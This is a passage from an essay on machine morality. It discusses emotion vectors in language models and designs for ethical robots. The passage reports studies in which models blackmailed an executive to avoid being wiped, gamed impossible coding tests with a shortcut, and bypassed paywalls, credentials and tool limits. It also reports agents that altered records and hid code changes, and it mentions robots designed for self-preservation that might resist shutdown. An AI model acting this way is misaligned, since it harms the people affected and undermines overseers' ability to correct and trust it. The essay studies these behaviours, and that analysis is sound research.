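A better reply is that the models inherited the products of human feeling. A colour-blind greengrocer can learn from his customers which apples are red, and he will usually be right because they can see the colour. Likewise, a model could learn what is cruel from people who were upset by cruelty. Some evidence supports this. *A moral Turing test* found that two early GPT-3.5 models were, like people, more reluctant to accept harm when it was hands-on. Greene attributes this reluctance in people to an emotional reaction. But the test's dilemmas are famous,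 so the models may just have read people's usual answers. The dumbfounding study found that models, like people, tend to condemn what would bother someone. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding pride or fear to a situation changed how models rated it, especially smaller models.

Language models seem to inherit more than particular answers to moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can detect broad moral categories in a model's internal activity. This suggests that a model can form moral concepts without being taught ethics directly.

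Models also inherit human moral attitudes incompletely. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek played narcissists, psychopaths and other unpleasant characters. The models gave all the characters much the same answers, with almost no regard for moral norms, unlike real people with those traits. Models can also be biased towards virtue. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had models answer survey questions as imaginary people, and its October 2026 tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The bias in its title may come from developers training models to behave well, so a model's moral answers are not simply an average of what people have written.

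If the inheritance reply is right, a being can judge well without feeling anything, provided that others have felt something and written it down. Sentimentalism would then be a theory of where moral knowledge comes from, as it largely is for Churchland. Semler could accept this version, which would no longer rule out a judge without feelings.

Someone could test even that version by training a model on text without any moral or emotional language, leaving only facts such as what injures animals and what they try to avoid. If the model then objected, unprompted, to the torture of the stray dog, that would be strong evidence that reasoning can reach moral conclusions without inherited feeling. If it could predict everything the dog would do but raised no objection, Hume's view would look more plausible. The experiment would be very hard to do properly, because almost everything people write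 about animals or one another expresses some attitude towards them.

An easier test would be to ask models about kinds of wrong that people have hardly written about. If models judged these as well as familiar wrongs, they could not just be copying people's reactions, though they might still be extending a pattern that began with human feeling. If they judged them much worse, that would support the view that models inherit their moral judgements from people.

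A sentimentalist might also deny that the models lack feeling in the sense that matters. Lazar raises the possibility that their moral judgements depend on internal states that function like emotions. Researchers have found directions in a model's activity that correspond to emotion concepts, known as emotion vectors, and can strengthen or weaken them. If weakening them damaged a model's moral judgement but not its arithmetic, that would support a sentimentalist who defines feelings by what they do. If its moral judgement survived, that sentimentalist would have to explain what function the feelings served.

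## What moves language models to act

In one of Anthropic's staged tests, a language model handles email for a fictional organisation. It learns from the emails that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the kind of reasoning that models often gave before they threatened to expose him. One wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail". But its main instruction was to serve American interests, which it could not do after a wipe, so it went ahead. The model correctly identified a moral problem without being told to look for one, but this did not change what it did.

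Perhaps the model is like Cleckley's psychopath and can say what is wrong without caring about it. Or perhaps something did motivate the model, but to do the wrong thing. Studies of models' internal activity offer some evidence about which explanation is right.

### Finding the vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to work out what to write next. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 very short stories about each, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions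 to cancel out anything common to every story, and removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral text.

A vector found this way might respond only to emotional words. To test this, the researchers wrote a message about taking Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain and varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, although the message never mentioned fear. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example with more moral content, in which a user wanted help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who were already spending heavily. The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, which identified the harm.

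Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the emotion vectors affect what the model prefers. They had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and rated each activity by its wins and losses, as chess players are rated. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Next they steered the model by adding one of the vectors to its activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its contests with some rival would now win about 77 per cent of them with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

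### Desperation and calm

The blackmail experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and discovered that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it used blackmail 22 per cent of the time when nobody altered its activations.

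The "desperate" vector first became active as the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so at that point it represented the executive's desperation. It peaked later, when the model worked out its own reply, noted that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail. It returned to normal when the model went back to routine email. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. Subtracting "calm" sometimes led the model to announce in capital letters that it was choosing blackmail over death.

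The same pattern appeared in coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Strengthening this vector increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it.

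The tone of the model's writing did not reliably show what was driving its behavior. With less "calm", it cheated amid outbursts and celebration. With more "desperate", it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. Frank's theory depends on signs that are hard to fake, but here a state could change the model's behavior without leaving any sign in the text.

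A moderate amount of anger made blackmail more likely, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as if nervousness had been holding the model back.

These experiments are good evidence that the vectors can change what the model does, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute, because steering may push activations further than they would go on their own. Anthropic also notes that the released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails.

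### The concept and the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions. They use the term for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of a person experiencing an emotion, and that the model's emotion concepts help to produce. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

A sceptic can go further and deny that the vectors are emotions in any sense. The researchers extracted the vectors from stories about characters, so the "desperate" vector captures the concept of desperation. A novelist uses that concept when she makes a ruined gambler rob his sister, but she may be content as she writes. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which would hardly show that the model was hungry or sore. The "desperate" vector's response to the executive's emails also supports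 the sceptic, since recognising someone else's desperation isn't the same as being desperate.

The comparison with the novelist works less well for conduct. The gambler in her novel can't rob a real person, but a model playing an assistant with access to a real email account can send someone a threat. For anyone who has to deal with the model, it matters little whether desperation or a concept of desperation caused it to act.

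How much these results matter to sentimentalists depends on what they think an emotion is. Véliz requires felt experience, so the results give her no reason to change her mind. Someone who defines guilt by what it does would look for a state that motivates amends, lasts until the person has made them and then fades. The vectors do motivate behavior, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no activity that persistently represents the assistant's emotional state. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, although the model can look back at its earlier activations. Desperation did build up over several failures in the coding task and subside at the end, but it subsided because the model had cheated successfully, so it hardly functioned as a conscience.

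In Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, neuroscientists at Stanford University call it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. The experiments therefore add little to the evidence about human morality, but they are relevant to whether a system built very differently from a brain could have states that serve some of the same functions as human emotions.

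### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove this misconduct through further training. They used three staged tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time on average, and the match with the figure for the early version of Sonnet 4.5 is a coincidence. The table shows how different kinds of further training changed Sonnet 4's rate.

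| Further training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI faces similar temptations and behaves well | 15% |
| The AI also reasons about its ethics and values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much training of that kind | about 1% |
| The AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting | 19% |

Showing the model thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI behaved just as well but also reasoned about its values helped far more. Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of examples in which the AI itself was tempted, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI only had to give advice and not act.

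The last row shows that practice at giving advice barely helped without the final rewriting, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why.

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Anthropic had instead trained the released Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so training directly on the test can hide a fault without fixing it.

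Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. When the collection was large enough, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described the AI's inner life, such as how it kept its composure in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether these descriptions mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. They suspect that models without enough relevant training act like the AIs in science fiction. In one of the tests, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

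A rationalist might welcome these results, since a model that learned reasons behaved better than one that learned only what to do. But training made the model tend to produce that kind of reasoning by adjusting its internal numbers, not by persuading it. The same adjustments may have changed what it was disposed to pursue. A follower of Hume can therefore say that training supplied the motive along with the argument. The stories make the results even harder to interpret, because they presented emotions and reasons together.

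It is also uncertain how well this training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This criticism comes from an insider, since Lindsey leads this research at the same company and helped to write the emotion study. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, because they compared methods and said they could not rule out harmful conduct in situations they had not tested. A follow-up to the blackmail research, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes other failures, including agents that altered records and one that hid a change to some code.

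### Working around restrictions

Models have also misbehaved where the consequences were real. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into computer systems without authorisation. The company had removed the usual safeguards against hacking to test the models, and a mistake in the set-up gave them access to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its poor operational security, the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and their motivated reasoning, which in people means arguing oneself into the conclusion one wants.

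Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or a credential, evaded limits on its own web tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world effects.

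Selfishness is a poor explanation when an agent gets past a paywall to finish somebody else's task, because the agent gains nothing for itself. It is also unclear whether the model recognised in each case that it was overstepping. If it did, it resembles the model that recognised blackmail and carried on. Otherwise, it missed the problem, and its good scores on written moral cases would be a poor guide to what it notices during a task.

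### The last round

Games allow a cleaner comparison of motives because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games against one another and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat. The models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in Axelrod's tournaments, and they knew which round was the last. The instructions gave the two moves neutral labels and did not identify either as cooperative.

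In the last round, each model, like the farmer bound for Florida, had no future dealings to consider. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, behaved as Gauthier's critics expect the farmer to. It cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. In its written reasoning, it often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round, then wrote about strategy and defection instead.

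Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. It wrote about fairness and mutual benefit to the end. Affonso suggests that such models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the final round. Some of the drop in cooperation may also be retaliation, because the models' opponents included programs that always defect.

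GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. Defecting this often is a bad strategy against a partner who reciprocates, even though it looks ruthlessly self-interested. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, cooperating in all ten earns 30, and defecting only in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro planned to do, earns 32. Of the three models, Gemini came closest to a competent straightforward maximiser.

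Language models often cooperate much more or much less than people do, which suggests that they don't simply imitate people. Across Affonso's cooperation games, models ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent cooperation, while people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperates less than people, and small open models cooperate more. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and several of the models more than 80 per cent.

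Human writing alone can't explain such a wide spread, since the companies presumably train their models on much of the same text. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. But cooperation also changed sharply between generations from the same developer. It fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive Google Flash models, so newer models may play differently again.

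Models can also reciprocate. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, recruited 234 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Tit-for-tat described the model's play best. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but once a person had defected, it kept punishing for longer than people do. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

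A purely selfish player might have achieved that same admirable record. Each round paid both players 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player nothing. Games lasted five rounds on average, so against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation would earn an average of 150 points and constant defection 105. Only a final round known to both players in advance could distinguish a reciprocator from a patient egoist, and this experiment had none.

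People adapted to the model too. A chat before the game raised their cooperation with it from 49 to 84 per cent. When they could chat before every round, 40 per cent played in a way consistent with unconditional cooperation with the model, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. GPT-5.2 did not exploit this trust, but Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would have.

### Which job of feeling

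A model that cooperates in the tenth and last round has some motive that doesn't depend on how its partner can respond. Frank thought feelings supply that motive in people. The games don't show that emotion vectors do so in Claude, but researchers could test this by weakening vectors such as "loving" or "guilty" and seeing whether the model begins to defect in the last round.

Feeling may have helped Ruth, in the care home, to notice a problem, weigh it, act on it and then make amends. The evidence that emotion vectors do any of this in Sonnet 4.5 is strongest for action. The researchers only measured the "afraid" vector when it rose with the dose of Tylenol. The model may have noticed the danger through that state, or the state may have followed from a judgement reached in some other way. Steering did change how attractive an activity was to the model, which is closer to giving a consideration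 more weight.

None of this influence is moral in itself. Desperation moved the model towards blackmail, as it moves some people towards crime, while calm and apparently nervousness restrained it. A sensible knave could also be calm, and he could be nervous only about getting caught. This would not have surprised Hume, who thought that passions lie behind bad conduct as well as good.

We learn least from these experiments about shame's role in motivating people to put things right. Sonnet 4.5 has a "guilty" vector, which makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. Researchers could test whether it also motivates repair by strengthening it just after the model has cheated on a coding task. If the model then admitted what it had done and withdrew the shortcut, the vector would be doing roughly what shame did for Ruth. If the model only apologised more and left the shortcut in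 place, the vector would have made it sound guilty without motivating it to make amends.

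## Machines designed from each account

Sonnet 4.5 developed a "guilty" vector as it learned from human writing, though nobody set out to give it one. Other designers have tried to build something like guilt into a machine on purpose, and others have hoped to manage without guilt by programming machines to work out what people would agree to.

A machine designed around agreement acts as either a judge or a party to the agreement. As a judge, it works out what the affected people would accept and has no stake in the answer, so it mainly needs to know what they want. As a party, it bargains on its own behalf, so it also needs a reason to keep its word.

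### A rule for the worst-off

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) designs a machine to act as a judge. He thinks morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, so engineers should tackle that problem directly instead of copying human moral psychology, which favours relatives and neglects people far away. He calls his theory contractarianism, but its reliance on Rawls's veil of ignorance makes it a form of contractualism.

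Leben models his "ethics engine" on a chess program, which lists the possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks one. The engine lists a robot's possible actions and estimates how each would change every person's share of life, health, opportunity and essential resources. Following Rawls, Leben calls these primary goods, because people need them whatever else they want. The engine then applies the maximin rule, which selects the action whose worst result for anyone is least bad.

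In one of Leben's examples, Ethan starts with 12 units of primary goods and Sean with 34. One action would leave them with 3 and 4, another with 33 and 48, and another with 28 and 59. The engine compares the changes:

| Ethan ends with | Sean ends with | Ethan's change | Sean's change | Worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −9 | −30 | −30 |
| 33 | 48 | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| 28 | 59 | +16 | +25 | +16 |

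It picks the last action. If two actions tie, it crosses one of the tied figures off each list and compares the next-worst results, a refinement called leximin. A robot that had to let either one person or five people die would therefore save the five. Leben had earlier favoured crossing off all the tied figures at once, which would have left the robot to toss a coin.

He first proposed the approach for driverless cars. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the car estimates each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre and applies maximin to those estimates. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) described this algorithm as sounding eminently feasible, in a comparison with one that always favours the driver.

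Leben supports leximin with a proof that it never rejects an outcome that would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. But under leximin, the number of people harmed matters only when losses are exactly equal. Suppose one person would lose 50 units of health under one action, and a hundred people would lose 49 units each under another. The engine chooses the second. Leben defends this by arguing that people behind the veil don't know how many others would share each fate, so they choose cautiously. It is hard to see why a robot that can count the people affected should ignore their number.

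The engine also has a step for consent. Without one, Leben points out, a robot shop assistant would refuse to sell cigarettes. When there is time, the robot asks people what they prefer and lets their answers override its assumptions. The more a person stands to lose, the more evidence the robot needs that they understand the choice and are making it freely. Animals count too, but only when no human would lose a primary good, so Leben's account protects the stray dog in the cellar more than Gauthier's does.

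### Choosing how hard to think

Levine and colleagues' resource-rational design also makes the machine a judge, but this one decides in each case whether to apply a rule or simulate a bargain among the people affected.

Researchers tested four language models on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In half the stories, breaking the rule would do slight harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. In the other half, it would do serious harm for a small gain. Models instructed to follow rules did well on the serious-harm stories and badly on the slight-harm ones. Models that simulated bargaining were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models that chose between the methods mostly saved bargaining for the cases that needed it, and got good results with less text.

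These scores measure agreement with the theory. The researchers decided in advance that mutual benefit determined the right answer, and the bargaining instructions told the models to treat whatever the bargainers agreed to as moral. The experiment is good evidence that models can follow the method, but it can't show that the method gives the right answers.

One scenario shows why this is worrying. An AI project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and can't be reached. Opening the archive would save the team's $1.2 million bonus pool and help secure Chloe's job. DeepSeek R1 rejected opening it when given no guidance on how to decide, but approved when it simulated a bargain, on the grounds that Chloe would probably consent. The researchers had marked approval as the correct answer. Yet Anthropic counted it as misbehaviour when Claude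 got round access restrictions to finish a task. The assistant that needs the email also imagines Chloe's answer, so it has an incentive to imagine her as generous.

### Weighing one person's reasons against another's

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a system that judges between people's reasons. Following Scanlon, it requires each reason to concern the person who gives it and to be one that anybody in the same position could give. Each reason has a weight for how strongly the action affects something the person values. The system discards reasons below a threshold and compares the rest, and the weightiest prevails.

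In one worked example, a household robot knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell his partner, who is talking to it. His privacy is a reason to keep quiet, with a weight of 3. Knowing would help her make informed choices, so her autonomy is a reason to tell her, with a weight of 2. With the threshold at 2, both reasons count, and the robot keeps quiet.

The system never adds reasons together, so ten people with reasons of weight 2 would still lose to the smoker. This protects individuals from being outvoted over trivial benefits, but a crowd with fairly serious objections also counts for no more than one of its members. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could exaggerate their weights to win. If the partner's autonomy had a weight of 4, the robot would tell her. They also concede that they have only an informal account of how a weight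 relates to Scanlon's test. This matters because a person may care intensely about an unreasonable objection.

### Machines that bargain for themselves

In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier propose that software agents agree on their own code of conduct. The agents would play many different games with one another, recognise each other from game to game, and propose rules that the others can accept or reject. Rules that survive repeated play would become the agents' code. Nallur and Collier trace the idea to Hume's view that morality grows out of social life, and they cite Gauthier for the claim that such a code can be rational.

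They described the scheme as work in progress and gave no results. They also assumed an answer to the compliance problem by specifying that an agent "will not deviate" from a code it has accepted. The farmer bound for Florida poses that problem because his neighbours cannot specify that he will keep his word. Because the agents' negotiating strength affects the terms, a code that they all accept might still be bad for the weaker agents, or for people who had no part in the bargaining.

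In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They worry that people and an AI with its own goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side has reason to attack first. If AI systems had these rights, both sides could expect to keep gaining from trade, and they would lose those gains if they fought.

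The earlier payoffs show how peace might be worth more than attacking. Suppose peace earns each side 2/3 a round, while a surprise attack earns 1 in the first round and 1/3 in each round of the war that follows. If there is always a nine in ten chance of another round, peace is worth about 6.7 in total and attacking is worth 4. But if the attack is so successful that the attacker earns 1 in every later round too, attacking is worth 10. Contract rights therefore give a self-interested AI a reason for peace only while people can still fight back or offer something it can't take, which is the problem of unequal power again. People would also have to convince the AI that they would respect its rights even when that became inconvenient.

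### Guilt, vulnerability and care

Ronald Arkin hoped that armed robots might behave better than soldiers because robots feel no fear, but he still wanted them to have something like guilt. Designers worried that a robot would fire at a grandmother as readily as at a tank, as IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* explains. Arkin and Ulam's *An ethical adaptor* (2009) presents a prototype that uses a guilt variable to change a robot's behaviour during a mission.

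In *Robotic Guilt*, Barker quotes a newspaper account of the mechanism. The program compares a weapon's expected damage with its actual damage. If the difference is large enough, the robot's guilt reaches a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon.

This variable does part of what guilt does in people, since a past harm limits what the robot will do next. But it rises only when the harm is greater than the robot predicted. A robot that correctly predicted it would kill ten bystanders would register no guilt, so something else has to rule out foreseen wrongs. Arkin used a separate component for this, which Nallur and Collier describe as checking the robot's plans against the laws of war. Giving up the weapon does nothing for anyone the robot has already hurt, whereas a guilty person may try to make amends. And if a robot could learn to lower its own guilt, the easiest way would be to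 predict more damage before each shot.

Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who treated Elliot, thinks machines need a body they can lose. In a lecture reported by HSE University, he said that robots must become vulnerable to become human-like. Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its overarching goal. Living things survive by homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature within the range that life requires, and an animal's feelings reflect how well it is doing. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that could sense danger to its existence would have to develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide it.

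Véliz would presumably find such a robot a better candidate for moral agency than a language model, if it really felt anything. But concern for oneself is only the first step in Churchland's account, and a robot designed only to survive might never care about anyone else. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, which today's delivery robots lack.

Proposals for artificial empathy try to supply concern for others more directly. Arkin and Ulam thought their method might extend to compassion and empathy. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) argue that robots need moral standards in eldercare and childcare as well as in war. In *Cognition with or Without Emotions?*, Pereira and Lopes (2020) think it is a mistake to say that machines can't have emotional motives because they have no hormones. They think emotions prepare an animal's responses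 in advance, and that a machine could do the same by imagining what might happen. They don't expect computers to be sad or afraid, but they expect something in them to serve the same function as sadness or fear. They also expect robots to interpret human emotions, though a robot could do this without caring about people, as a confidence trickster does.

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother and her baby are the only good example of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. He thinks that if AI systems become much cleverer than people, people will be safe only if the systems care about them as a mother cares about her baby. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such systems.

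The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the framing and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, preferred to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to people.

Hinton's proposal addresses the weakest point of the contract designs. If Mohseni is right, people with no leverage over an AI are safe only if it values their welfare for its own sake, and maternal care is the clearest case of such concern. But a baby has only limited control over its mother, who comes when it cries but also decides when it sleeps and takes the scissors away. Li's objection is therefore strong, since adults want a say in their own lives as well as protection. Mothers also favour their own children, so a maternal AI would need some way to be fair to everyone else's.

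### The robot and the lift

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot is carrying blood for a man who is bleeding during surgery. It is waiting for a lift when a nurse in the operating theatre radios it to go to the front of the queue. Ahead of it are an old woman on a trolley, in some pain and on her way to a scan, and a visitor who has told nobody that their father is dying upstairs. The lift can take either the trolley or the robot and one standing person, and the next one comes in four minutes. A hospital rule requires robots to wait their turn.

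| Design | What the robot must represent | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | How each choice changes everyone's primary goods | The visitor's farewell |
| Rule or simulated bargain | The rule, the stakes and what each person would accept | Facts that would have made it stop and think |
| Weighted reasons | Each person's reasons and their weights | Reasons its designers didn't provide for |
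| Guilt variable | Expected and actual harm | Harm it expected, and its first victim |
| Vulnerable body | Its own condition | Everyone else's condition |
| Empathy | The feelings of people it can observe | The man in the theatre |

Leximin gives a good answer when the robot is carrying blood. If the man would lose 30 units of health if the robot waited, and the old woman would lose 5 if it went first, the robot should go first. If it were carrying clean sheets, nobody would lose anything if it waited, so it should wait. But seeing one's father before he dies isn't a primary good, since people can pursue other goals without it. Leben's consent step lets a person accept a loss of her own health, but it doesn't seem to let her make a claim on others because she wants to say goodbye.

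A robot that simulates bargaining could interpret the queue's rule sensibly, and could give the farewell its proper weight if it knew about it. Levine and colleagues discuss a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only", which might permit an ordinary car carrying medical staff but not an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit. The rule about robots also has a purpose, which the need for blood outweighs but the need for sheets doesn't. The simulated bargain has to include the man in surgery, even though he is unconscious. It also has to be the kind Scanlon or Rawls describes, because the old woman and the visitor know they aren't the ones bleeding, so they have nothing to gain from letting the robot pass.

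A robot with contract rights might offer them something for their place. That would be fair enough between people who can bargain, but the old woman may be too ill or confused to negotiate. The robot's right to make a contract doesn't establish what she is owed.

The feeling-based designs have the opposite strengths. An empathetic robot might notice that the visitor is crying, but it could then let her go first and delay the blood because it can't see the man upstairs. A robot with Arkin and Ulam's variable might jump the queue with sheets, discover that the old woman had missed her scan, and stop jumping queues. That would be too late to help her, and if the robot applied the restriction to every load, it would make the next surgical patient wait. A robot with a vulnerable body might hurry only because its battery was low.

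A combined design could use each part for what it does best. The robot would follow the rule for routine loads. A sympathy component would look for signs of trouble, such as tears or a grey face, and when it found them, the robot would treat the case as more serious and stop to think. The robot would then use imagined agreement to decide who went first, and would include the people it couldn't see. The sympathy component could prompt that decision but shouldn't make it, because the patients who cried loudest would then always get the lift.

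Getting people's actual agreement would sometimes be easier than imagining what they would agree to. The robot could say that it was carrying blood for an operation and ask whether anyone urgently needed to go up. That takes a few seconds and gives the visitor a chance to mention her father. She and the robot could then share the lift, which nobody would have thought of if the only question had been who should go first.

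After the delivery, a state that worked like guilt would compare what the robot had predicted with what happened to the people it had delayed. If the old woman had missed her scan, the state would keep the missed scan at the top of the robot's list until the robot had told the scanning department and someone had found her another appointment. The state would then fade. It would also make the robot less likely to jump the queue for minor reasons, but no less likely to do so for blood. Unlike Arkin and Ulam's variable, it would have to respond to expected harm as well, because the robot predicted from the start that she would wait longer in pain, and it owes her at least an apology.

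The parts could still fail together. If the robot mistook the old woman's silence for comfort, it would give her too little weight in the imagined bargain and wouldn't check for harm afterwards. Designers would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the robot's own perception, such as a porter who can tell it to wait.
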